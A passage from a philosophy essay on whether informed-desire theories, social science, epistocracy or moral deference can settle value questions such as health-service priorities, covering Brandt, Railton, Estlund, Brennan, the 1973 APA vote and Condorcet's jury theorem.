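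Moral naturalists try to close this gap. They are realists who hold that moral facts are natural facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006). One of the best known, the American philosopher Peter Railton, disputes A. J. Ayer's view of moral argument in *Moral Realism* (1986). Ayer claimed that people can argue about a moral question only if they already share some values, and he thought this set morality apart from science. Railton replies that scientists are in the same position, because evidence alone never forces anyone to accept a theory. They need standards for choosing between theories, and which standards it is rational to use depends partly on what they want.

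Railton accepts that a person can recognise a moral standard without caring about it. Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it pays. The knave can agree that justice serves the general welfare and that his own conduct is unjust, and still ask why he should care. So even if social scientists proved that a policy was just, this might not give the knave any reason to want it. To find out what is good for a particular person, Railton starts from that person's own desires and corrects them.

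### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Railton drew partly on the work of Richard Brandt, whose book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposed a test for desires. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". Nobody has to carry out the therapy, since the question is what would happen if someone did. It would go like this:

1. The person takes one desire, such as a wish to start smoking, and gathers the available facts that bear on it.
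2. She pictures these facts as vividly as she can, and does so repeatedly, at suitable times.
3. Nobody praises, shames, rewards or threatens her. Brandt called this value-free reflection, because only facts and logic are supposed to influence her.
4. If the desire disappears, it was irrational. If it remains, it is rational, however odd it seems to other people.

Brandt expected facts to change desires because people learn many of their desires by association and can unlearn them. He pointed to treatments in which patients changed partly by confronting facts about what they wanted or feared. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper considers a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he would be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty seems too far away to worry about. If he pictured that fear often enough, he might lose the desire to start smoking.

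A test of this kind would suit a health service because it seems to need no moral expert. A psychologist could in principle estimate whether a desire would survive, since that is a question about cause and effect. Brandt also meant the test to guide decisions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses his example of a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask which job he would prefer after the therapy. Suppose only Harvard's prestige keeps him from accepting the offer, and he learned to love prestige from parents who praised him for little else. That love might not survive once he saw clearly where it came from and how little prestige adds to an ordinary working day.

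Velleman objects that the same facts can be presented in many ways and that desires may respond differently to each. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, also criticises Brandt over the manner of presentation. The dying man who wants every further week could read a leaflet about how long the drug prolongs life on average, watch a film of patients being sick on a ward, or watch a film of a birthday party that one patient lived to attend. All three could be accurate, and both films would be vivid. His desire for more time might fade after the first film and grow after the second, and Brandt's instructions don't specify which one he should see. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even philosophers changed their choice of programme when the description switched from lives saved to deaths. Whoever chooses the presentation has to make a value judgement about which influences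 are proper, so a therapist could help determine the result much as the organiser of a panel could.

Brandt's account faces a similar difficulty about which facts are relevant. It treats a fact as relevant to a desire if thinking about the fact would make a difference to the desire. But facts can do this by disgusting people. Someone who vividly imagined what was happening in everybody's stomach might lose the wish to dine with friends, and it would be strange to conclude that the wish was irrational. Meanwhile, a bully who can picture his victim's pain in detail and still enjoy it passes the test. If a defender of Brandt replies that a sensible person knows which facts ought to change her mind, then her desires are rational because she judges well, and the test still requires good judges.

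### Railton's informed adviser

Railton replaces the therapy with an imaginary adviser, a fully informed version of the person whose good is in question. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how philosophers arrived at this idea by correcting simpler definitions of what is good for someone:

- *What she desires.* She may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.
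- *What she would desire if she had full information about it.* She may be unable to understand the information, or may not know what the alternatives would be like.
- *What she would desire if she understood everything, had experienced every life open to her and reasoned well.* This person may be too different from her. An uneducated labourer's informed self might have discovered the joy of proving theorems, but that hardly makes a hard mathematical problem good for the labourer.
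- *What that informed person would want her to want, given her actual situation.* This is Railton's view.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of his body, tastes and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. On Railton's account, they are good for him because of the facts about him, not because Lonnie-Plus would approve. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would approve.

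These facts help explain why Tad, another traveller in the same condition, perks up after drinking the clear fluids he happens to want, while Lonnie stays listless. If Lonnie later drinks some water by chance and feels better, he may come to want it the next time he is ill. A psychologist could study this process and sometimes tell that a person's wants are bad for him before he notices. The account does not require everyone to want the same things. Railton thinks no single kind of life is likely to suit everybody, and he accepts that some people may have an interest in things that others find repulsive.

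Lonnie's case is easy, however, because he already wants to feel better and is mistaken only about the means. Zhuang asks about things that are good in themselves. In his example, David is miserable in a foreign country and thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment, and Zhuang asks whether David's adviser should want him to go. If nobody else can tell whether music is good for David, Zhuang argues, the account rests on David's own unexplained desires and becomes circular. If people can tell from his present tastes, his good depends on his state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid, and the account overlooks people who have never heard music but would love it. People might instead judge by the tastes David would have if he were fully informed, but the actual David could still be bored at the festival.

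The charge of circularity seems the weakest part of this argument, since there can be facts about David that no outsider can discover. But a health service needs outsiders to discover them. If they can't, then even if Railton is right about what a person's good is, psychologists couldn't identify it in the cases where people most need to know.

Shemmer raises a different problem, about the adviser's motives. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour. Similarly, an informed self who wanted a life of leisure for herself and hard work for her uninformed counterpart might be unkind. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account was supposed to define. Shemmer considers the weaker requirement that the adviser be able,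 at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. If a man's informed self converts to a religion, and the facts permit the conversion without requiring it, the man can reasonably decline to follow. By the same standard, a doctor who tells a patient "you would want this if you knew what I know" owes the patient reasons that someone on the patient's side could accept.

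### Can one person compare every life?

The adviser also has to know what each possible life would be like. Connie Rosati argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that this requirement causes two problems. Norlin (1995) illustrates them in a review with the example of a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To understand how her friends feel, her adviser must have empathy that she lacks. The woman might then be unmoved by what the adviser wants for her, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

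Rosati concludes that such advice may have no authority for the woman. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, she already has a motive for listening to a kinder version of herself. This reply applies only to people who have such wishes, but many do, including the frightened man who wished he cared more about spending his time at home.

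It is also unclear whether such an adviser could exist. A person can try peach and liquorice ice cream and compare them without becoming a different person. But appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of character from appreciating a life of complete obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

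*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) also argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, outlines the options Sobel considers. The adviser could live the lives one after another, but then memories of the earlier lives would change the later ones. For example, a monk's contentment may depend on his never having known anything else. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but this would produce a series of verdicts from people with different outlooks, with no obvious way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

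Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Gwern's post reports two further replies. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a roughly accurate ranking, since people manage with rough comparisons every day. Anton Tupa doubts that the adviser must live a life to assess it, and suggests that knowing the facts about it may be enough. Railton himself allows several options to be equally good for someone, so he doesn't need a complete ranking. The objections are strongest against claims about whole lives. A patient choosing between a month on a ward and a month at home can learn a good deal about both from people who have tried them, without first experiencing very different ways of life.

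David Enoch asks why anyone who bases value on desire should want to improve people's desires. People check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and checking the batteries would be pointless. If desires make things good in the same way, it is unclear what mistakes information could correct. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) responds with examples that suggest an answer. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants a happy marriage and will not have one with him. Learning that they are incompatible would help direct her desire toward what she really wants, and she wouldn't need to know everything about every other life she could lead.

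Murphy would go further and drop the requirement of ideal information. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, keeps a modest version, in which people can be wrong about how to get what they value and can decide how much weight to give what an imagined, better-informed self would say. Carlsmith doubts that this imagined self is an authoritative standard, and his doubt would also apply to proposals that AI should act on humanity's "extrapolated volition". Norlin suggests that Rosati could accept a standard based on everything a person is capable of knowing. A panel can try to meet something like that standard by giving its members evidence and time before asking what they think. Psychologists can help with this, but they cannot consult a fully informed version of anyone.

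### "As judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from economic models of rational choice, have put a similar idea into practice. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and firms arrange choices to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". For example, a cafeteria has to put some food first, and customers tend to take what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein would put the fruit before the cake and leave both on sale. They had earlier described bad decisions as those people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. So "as judged by themselves" usually refers to what the customer would choose under better conditions, not what she chooses at the counter.

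In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this standard treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists then try to remove the shell's effects to discover what the agent wants, but psychologists have found no such agent. Suppose that a customer takes cake when it is displayed first and fruit when fruit is displayed first. An economist may say that the customer truly prefers fruit and that the display interferes with this preference, but the customer may have no preference independent of the display. More intelligence would help him calculate calories, but no calculation would tell him how much pleasure to give up for his health.

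Sunstein has replied that the standard is often easy to apply. A driver who uses satellite navigation has chosen her destination, so a better route helps her by her own standards. He accepts that the standard is harder to use when the way options are arranged shapes the preferences people later use to judge the result. It works well for the driver because she has already chosen her goal. The goal is still in dispute in the cafeteria and in the dying man's choice between more months of life and comfort. A psychologist who says the man's true self wants comfort may have found a conflict in him and taken one side of it.

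### A vote on a diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association once classed same-sex desire as a mental disorder, listing homosexuality in the first two editions of its diagnostic manual, published in 1952 and 1968. Gay activists disrupted the association's meetings from 1970 onwards and then argued their case before its committees. On 15 December 1973 the board of trustees voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to remove the diagnosis.

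Opponents, many of them psychoanalysts, petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. In April 1974 just over 10,000 members voted: 5,854 (58%) supported the board, 3,810 (38%) opposed it, and the rest abstained. The question was not wholly scientific, which weakens the critics' complaint that nobody settles a scientific question by ballot.

Part of the dispute over whether homosexuality was a mental illness was a question for research. Psychoanalysts had based their views largely on patients, who had come to them because they were unhappy. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men who were not in treatment, matched for age, education and intelligence. Experts who examined the men's personality tests without knowing which men were gay could not tell the groups apart better than chance. This was strong evidence against the claim that homosexuality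 always goes with mental illness, though the sample was small and included no women. Research could also examine whether a gay person's distress came from the desire itself or from the threat of being arrested or fired, and whether treatment could change anyone's orientation.

But the psychiatrists also had to decide what to count as a disorder. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, proposed that a disorder should regularly cause distress or impair a person's general ability to function. Some of his opponents thought that a failure to develop in the normal heterosexual way was enough. Hooker's tests could show that gay men met one definition of health, but psychiatrists could not choose a definition by testing. Spitzer said that removing the diagnosis did not mean homosexuality was as valuable as heterosexuality. The association also created a new category, sexual orientation disturbance,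 for people who were troubled by their orientation or wanted to change it. A successor to that category stayed in the manual until 1987.

Suppose a gay man in 1965 had undergone Brandt's therapy and repeatedly and vividly pictured a police raid, his name in the newspaper and the loss of his job. These were real dangers, and picturing them might well have weakened his desire. The desire would then have counted as less rational, though the law and employers were largely to blame for the dangers. Psychiatrists could have avoided some of their mistakes by studying people who were not patients and by listening earlier to gay people, who knew things about their lives that the profession did not.

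### A priesthood of sociologists

Auguste Comte, who gave sociology its name, wanted social scientists to have this sort of authority over a whole society. He believed that human thought passes through three stages: theological, metaphysical, and "positive" or scientific. In the Middle Ages the Church had guided people's beliefs while kings and lords governed their actions. Comte thought that the Church had lost credibility and that a new "spiritual power" of scientifically trained philosophers should replace it. They would run education, advise on morals and shape public opinion, while leaders of industry held political power. In an 1822 essay, Comte wrote that there is no liberty of conscience in astronomy or physics, since everybody would think it absurd not to trust what competent people have established. He expected the same to become true of politics once it became a science.

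John Stuart Mill had admired Comte. He agreed that people who had not studied a subject would reasonably rely on those who had, and that moral and political opinion might one day rest on similar trust. But he opposed an organised body to direct that opinion. If the people who had studied morals came to agree, others would start to trust them without one, and if they did not agree, the body would be enforcing one opinion among several. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that Comte's system aimed at "a despotism of society over the individual". His objection holds even if Comte's philosophers know a great deal, because an official priesthood could discourage the criticism that would reveal its mistakes.

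Émile Durkheim made a more careful attempt to derive guidance from sociology. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he compared the sociologist to a doctor, who can recommend treatment because he can tell health from disease. He defined a social fact as normal if it is general among societies of the same type at the same stage of development, and as pathological if it departs from that pattern. The sociologist should then confirm that a fact is normal by showing how it depends on the conditions of life in such societies. Durkheim concluded that crime is normal, because every known society has some, although a particular rate of crime may be too high. He thought crime could even be useful, and gave the example of Socrates, who was a criminal under Athenian law but whose independence of thought helped to prepare a new morality.

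Durkheim's method gives politicians a definite aim and a reason not to try to abolish things that no society has managed without. But it reaches a recommendation only by assuming that the normal is healthy and that health is worth having. Slavery was general in many ancient societies and their economies depended on it, so by Durkheim's definition it would probably count as normal there. A slave could have accepted all the sociology and still objected to slavery. Socrates, by contrast, departed from what was general in Athens, and his contemporaries could not have learned from that whether to admire or condemn him.

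Max Weber thought that social scientists who drew such conclusions were passing off their own values as findings. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, he wrote that an empirical science "cannot tell anyone what he should do". In his view, a scientist can still say whether a given means will achieve a given end and what else it will bring about, including any loss of other things people value. She can also explain what ideal lies behind an end and whether that end is consistent with the person's other aims. The choice is then up to the person who has to act. For the health service, a social scientist could show that the public wants both the largest total gain in health and priority for the sickest, and estimate how much of one must be given up to get more of the other. This is close to what Mintz-Woo's weak moral expert does, except that the social scientist has better facts.

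### Aims, means and sufficient evidence

Thomas Christiano based a theory of democracy on a division much like Weber's. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argued that citizens should choose their society's aims, including how to trade one against another, and that politicians, officials and experts should find the means. Citizens can't master epidemiology and tax law, but they can think about what kind of society they want. They remain in charge as long as the experts sincerely and competently pursue the aims citizens have chosen. On this view, experts should estimate survival times, but a health economist has no more authority than other citizens to decide what a month of comfort is worth.

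People often don't know their aims until they have seen what the means involve, as NICE's participants found when they learned where the money for new treatments comes from. Means can also matter in themselves. If a cheaper hospice requires patients to die far from their families, choosing it is partly a decision about aims. So although it is attractive to have citizens choose aims and experts choose means, both groups need to go back and forth between the two. Experts should also report the side effects that citizens might care about, which requires some idea of what citizens value.

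In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that experts make value judgements even in their own part of the work. He assumed that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free from defects.

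Let *p* be the probability that a cancer drug extends life as its maker claims. Let *B* be the benefit of accepting the claim if it is true, and *H* the harm of accepting it if it is false, both compared with rejecting it. Accepting has the better expected result when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm and the benefit are equal, *p* must exceed 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, *p* must exceed 0.9. Two statisticians who both put *p* at 0.8 could therefore disagree about whether to accept the claim, because one cares more about patients who miss an effective drug and the other about patients whose nursing care is cut to pay for a useless one.

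Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, for example, and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He said that a scientist who reports the figure must accept that the probability is 0.8, and so must decide that the evidence for it is good enough. Scientists also decide which trials to include and when to stop collecting data, usually with some view of which errors matter.

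Still, Jeffrey's advice reduces the problem. A panel that hears "the drug works" is relying on somebody else's view of *B* and *H*. If it hears the probability that the drug works, and how that probability would change under other reasonable assumptions, its members can decide for themselves how much worse it would be to fund a useless drug than to refuse a good one.

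## If some people judged values better, should they decide?

Some people may be better than others at judging which mistakes would be worse. Suppose one of them, Grace, knows better than almost anyone how much a month of comfort is worth compared with a month of life. Should the health service let her decide? In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund used "epistocracy" to mean rule by people who know more. Philosophers also use it for voting systems that give such people extra power. Most of the debate is about whole governments, but the arguments also apply to putting Grace in charge of one budget.

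### Guardians, extra votes and exams

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. He wanted a small class of guardians to rule instead. The most promising would study mathematics from age twenty and philosophical argument from thirty, then spend fifteen years in military and public posts. At fifty, the best of them would come to know what goodness is and take turns governing. They would own no land or gold, and so have little to gain from power.

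Aristotle doubted that a wise few would be the best rulers even if they were wiser than everyone else. Estlund illustrates the point with a standardised test. The best student would do better if she worked with the next few best, even though adding them lowers the group's average ability. So Grace might be wiser than any other individual but less wise than a group that includes her. Aristotle made an exception for a person so far ahead that consulting others would only do harm. His argument is a reason to hear from other people but not necessarily to give them a vote, since Grace could listen to patients and nurses and then decide alone.

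John Stuart Mill wanted nearly everyone to have a vote and educated people to have more than one. In an 1859 pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. He did not want the educated to be able to outvote everybody else. In a town of 800 unskilled labourers and 100 professionals with six votes each, the professionals would need the support of 101 labourers to get a majority, compared with 351 if everyone had one vote. Britain had a milder version of plural voting until Parliament abolished the university seats in 1948. Graduates of certain universities could vote for their university's MPs as well as where they lived.

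Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, finds three arguments in Mill for giving educated people extra votes. The extra votes would stop the working class from using its numbers to pass laws in its own interest. They would show that society values intellectual excellence. Most importantly, Mill thought educated people's opinions were more likely to be right and so should count for more. But he also called it a "personal injustice" to leave someone with no vote at all. This is puzzling if votes are only a means to good government, because there would then be no reason to count an opinion that is worth nothing. Turner's solution is that Mill thought votes had two purposes. A vote communicates a person's interests and perspective, which requires no special competence, and it helps to steer policy towards the common good, which does. The distinction is useful for the health service,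 because a patient with muddled views about the budget may still be the best source on what his illness is like.

A more recent proposal would take votes away instead of adding them. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, starts from three imaginary juries. One ignores the evidence, one relies on conspiracy theories, and one convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that nobody should enforce these juries' verdicts, even correct ones. He infers a competence principle, that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, if the decision or the people making it are incompetent or morally unreasonable. Voters choose governments, which make decisions with these effects, so he concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before they can vote, perhaps by passing an exam on basic social science and the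 candidates.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund accepts much of this. He agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which these are. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, means something modest by political truth: if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Denying that anybody has political expertise also has a price. Daniel Viehoff notes in *Authority and Expertise* that it would make it difficult to understand how people criticise politicians and choose between candidates. Estlund's argument against epistocracy goes roughly like this:

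1. Some answers to political questions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them.
2. It does not follow that these people may rule. That needs a further principle connecting knowledge with power.
3. Nobody has authority over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
4. For any group that claims to know best, some qualified point of view can reject the claim.
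5. So the group's knowledge does not give it authority, even if the knowledge is real.

People who overlook the second step commit what he calls the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Darwall raised a similar objection to Raz's account of authority. Doctors are allowed to operate on patients mainly because the patients have consented, but few people have ever consented to their government.

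In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund argues against a rule that whoever knows best may make the laws. If Catholics are right about God, the rule would let them govern everyone else, including people with sensible reasons for not being Catholic. He thinks the rule is no more justified when the people who know best are economists.

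The argument depends mostly on its third premise. A qualified point of view need not be correct, but it must not be crazy or vicious. An atheist can object to being governed by the pope even if the pope is right, while a Nazi's objection to racial equality doesn't count. Estlund doesn't say exactly which views qualify, and someone has to decide, so the regress about who chooses the choosers returns. But the premise counts against Grace even without a precise boundary, because a nurse who thinks Grace undervalues time with one's children is neither crazy nor vicious.

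Estlund doesn't think fairness alone could justify democracy either. Flipping a coin between two policies would treat everyone equally, since no one could influence the result, and it would be much cheaper than an election. People prefer elections partly because they expect voters to do better than a coin. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials have some tendency to get the right answer. In his view, laws can likewise have authority if they come from the most reliable procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view, even if a procedure that isn't acceptable to all of them would be more reliable.

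Estlund explains the duty to obey by what people ought to agree to. Suppose a friend who has often helped you asks you to clean out his garage under his direction, and it would be wrong to refuse. Estlund thinks you are then under his authority whether or not you agree. Grace's supporters could likewise argue that it would be wrong to refuse her help in spending the health budget well. Estlund would have to reply that people can reasonably doubt Grace's judgement, so they do nothing wrong by refusing. Both of his arguments therefore depend on the fourth premise.

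### Who else comes with the educated?

The fourth premise is easy to defend when the experts claim wisdom, because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Mill avoided some of that disagreement by proposing extra votes for the educated. Hardly anyone can reasonably deny that a well-educated population tends to govern itself better, other things being equal. Estlund accepts this but denies that it supports giving the educated extra votes. Suppose that the people who seek education in some country are more racist than the rest, and remain so afterwards. Their racism might cancel out the benefit of what they learned. Extra votes for graduates would give these racist views more weight in elections, whereas educating everybody would not.

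Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe this demographic objection, together with the objection from disagreement about who is competent, as the standard case against epistocracy. The demographic objection applies even if nobody votes selfishly, because people with good intentions can still misjudge lives they have never led. Statistical adjustments for race, class and sex would not fully answer it, because educated people may share other biases that nobody has thought to measure. Estlund claims that it would be reasonable to suspect such biases, given the history of claims to superior judgement, but he does not claim that they exist.

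Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise the worry as a problem of selection bias. Choosing voters for their observed competence may also select for other traits. Suppose people who pass an exam on health policy are usually healthy and well paid. They may understand hospital budgets better than those who fail, yet nearly all of them may underestimate how much a weekly visit from a nurse matters to someone who lives alone. Excluding those who fail could then raise the voters' average knowledge but make their decision worse.

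In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl made a broader case against rule by guardians. He argued that a good guardian would need to know what ends are worth pursuing, be disposed to pursue them, and know how to achieve them. Few people excel at all three. Knowing what nuclear weapons can do, for example, does not make someone an expert on how much risk of destruction a country should accept to deter an enemy. Dahl also doubted that moral knowledge was certain enough to justify giving anyone final control. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can still change doctors, but a people who hand government over to guardians may have no way to take it back. Power may also corrupt even guardians who started out well.

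Dahl presumed that each adult is the best judge of his or her own interests unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. This is persuasive when a patient is choosing her own treatment. It is less useful for deciding how to divide money between her and a stranger, because she is not the best judge of the stranger's interests. In that case, Dahl's other principle, that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, is a stronger reason not to let either of them decide alone.

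### Brennan's replies

Brennan denies that he commits the expert/boss fallacy, because he claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from having power over others, not that competence entitles anyone to it. These claims are different, since a hospital can dismiss a drunk surgeon without giving every sober person the right to operate. But taking votes from some people increases the power of the others. If an exam excludes half the electorate, each remaining voter's share of the vote doubles, and the people who failed have to obey laws made without them. They can fairly ask why the others should have this extra power.

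He accepts, for the sake of argument, that no exam would satisfy every qualified point of view. Sally, for example, may know nothing about the candidates but vote well by copying her sensible sister, and she would fail the exam. An exam on economics may exclude someone who thinks civil liberties are all that matters in this election. This second example raises a problem about values even though the questions are factual, because the examiner has to decide which facts are important enough to ask about.

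Brennan then argues that such an exam would still be less unjust than universal suffrage. Democracies already exclude children, including a few seventeen-year-olds who would vote more sensibly than many adults. Reasonable people could object to any particular voting age, but few think it a terrible injustice. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is more like enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent. The comparison with age is weaker than it looks, because everyone starts as a child and becomes a voter by waiting, so an age limit treats people alike over their whole lives. Brennan says nearly anyone could pass the exam with enough effort, but that effort would be harder for a carer with two jobs than for a retired professor, and some people would probably never pass.

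Brennan has several replies to the demographic objection. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he grants that in American surveys white people show more political knowledge than black people, the rich more than the poor, the employed more than the unemployed, and men more than women. But he argues that if past injustice keeps some groups out of medical school, the remedy is to correct the injustice, not to let people without medical degrees perform surgery. This analogy misses part of the objection, because having been poor does not usually help someone perform surgery but might help them make decisions about welfare. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Brennan questions the empirical assumption that epistocracy would harm the disadvantaged, because poor people may not know which policies would help them, and voters seem to care about more than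 their own interests. Estlund accepts the second point. He reports that his students nearly always say that most people vote selfishly and that they themselves vote for the common good.

Brennan also argues that some kinds of epistocracy escape the objection. In one, everyone votes, answers a quiz and reports characteristics such as income, race and sex. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same mix of characteristics would have voted if everyone had scored full marks on the quiz. The political scientist Scott Althaus used a similar method and found that a better-informed American public would have systematically different preferences from the actual one. In effect, the method applies a modest full-information account to a whole electorate. It removes only the measured imbalances between informed and uninformed people. If informed poor people differ from other poor people in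 religion or family background, and these weren't measured, the statisticians may attribute the effect of that difference to knowledge.

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that Estlund fails to rule out every form of epistocracy. In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) objects to Brennan's case for epistocracy, arguing that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness and overlooks that bad voting doesn't affect everyone equally. For example, a clever voter may know which policy would protect poor patients and still vote against it. Brennan admits that a party in power might rig the exam and that nobody knows how well such a system would work. He suggests trying it first in one American state.

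Brennan's proposal has an even more basic weakness for deliberation about values. An exam on social science tests whether people know the facts about a drug or a budget, but Grace is supposed to be especially good at judging what these are worth. Brennan's principle does address values by banning morally unreasonable decision-makers. The ban is persuasive in extreme cases, such as a person who thinks that the pain of patients of another race matters less, but it would leave most people qualified to discuss how to weigh months of life against comfort.

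### Believing Grace

People can trust Grace's judgement without giving her any power. A panel member who believes that comfort should come first just because Grace says so shows moral deference. He treats her as a theoretical authority but keeps his own vote.

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but learns from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong. Eleanor believes her without thinking about it further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands can explain why an action is wrong, follow other people's explanations, and work out what to think about similar cases. Eleanor would have to ask her friend again about leather shoes. Hills argues that good character requires responding to moral reasons oneself, so people should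 usually use testimony to improve their understanding instead of deferring to it.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asked why moral deference seems odd. She called deference "pure" when someone relies on another person for the moral judgement itself, not for non-moral facts. A visitor can sensibly trust a local's directions to the station. If there are moral facts, and some people know them better, trusting those people about morality should be just as sensible. That it seems odd is a problem for moral realists, though it doesn't refute them. The credentials problem may explain some of the oddness, and so may Hills's point about understanding, which people rarely need when they ask for directions.

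Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference by using harder examples. She thinks it is reasonable for an engaged couple to ask their siblings whether it would be wrong to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. In another of her cases, a journalist wonders how much to tell her family about a dangerous assignment. Someone who phoned an adviser before rescuing a drowning child would seem to lack ordinary decency, because the rescue is so obviously right. Asking for help with a difficult case like the wedding suggests no such defect.

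Dowding replies that these people are mostly not deferring. The couple want to know how the parents will react, which is partly a factual question, and to check that they haven't overlooked anything. They probably have a tentative answer already and will make the final decision themselves. This seems true of many requests for advice, but perhaps not all. If the siblings know no more about the parents than the couple do, and the couple are still torn, the couple could reasonably rely on the sibling with the better moral judgement.

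David Enoch's case for deference rests on the risk to other people. Suppose a man who always comes round to Alon's view of his country's wars has to cast the deciding vote on funding another one. If he follows his own judgement while believing that Alon's is better, he exposes the war's victims to a greater risk of being wronged than necessary, so that he can work out the answer himself. That seems self-indulgent. It is a strong reply to Hills, because gaining moral understanding for oneself is a poor reason to risk someone else's life.

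Dowding thinks the man would be trusting Alon to stay calm, not to know more about morality. Alon resists the early patriotic feeling and so predicts what the man will think once he has calmed down. But people also check a weather forecaster's predictions against what they later see, and she is still predicting the weather. If the man's later verdicts are usually correct, Alon's record is evidence that Alon is right about the wars. Those verdicts may be unreliable, though, since the man may have turned against each war only because he was tired of it.

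### One expert against a majority

Deferring to the best judge on a panel may make the other members more reliable without making the panel more reliable. Suppose Grace gives the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions, while each of the other members gets 55% right. If they all copy her, the panel is right 70% of the time. If they each vote on their own judgment, the majority may be right more often than that.

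The reason is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Take three people who are each right 55% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. So a majority is right 57.4% of the time, slightly more often than any one member. In general, if *n* people are each right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* greater than half of *n* gives the majority's accuracy:

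| Each person's accuracy | 1 person | 31 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, independent | 55% | 71% | 84% |
| 45%, independent | 45% | 29% | 16% |
| 55%, but on half the questions everyone gives the same answer | 55% | 63% | 70% |

If their errors are independent, a majority of 31 ordinary people is right slightly more often than Grace, and a majority of 101 is right much more often. But the theorem applies to experts too. A majority of five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time would be right 84% of the time, as often as a majority of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time. Larger groups are more reliable if their members are better than chance, and greater individual accuracy can make up for smaller numbers.

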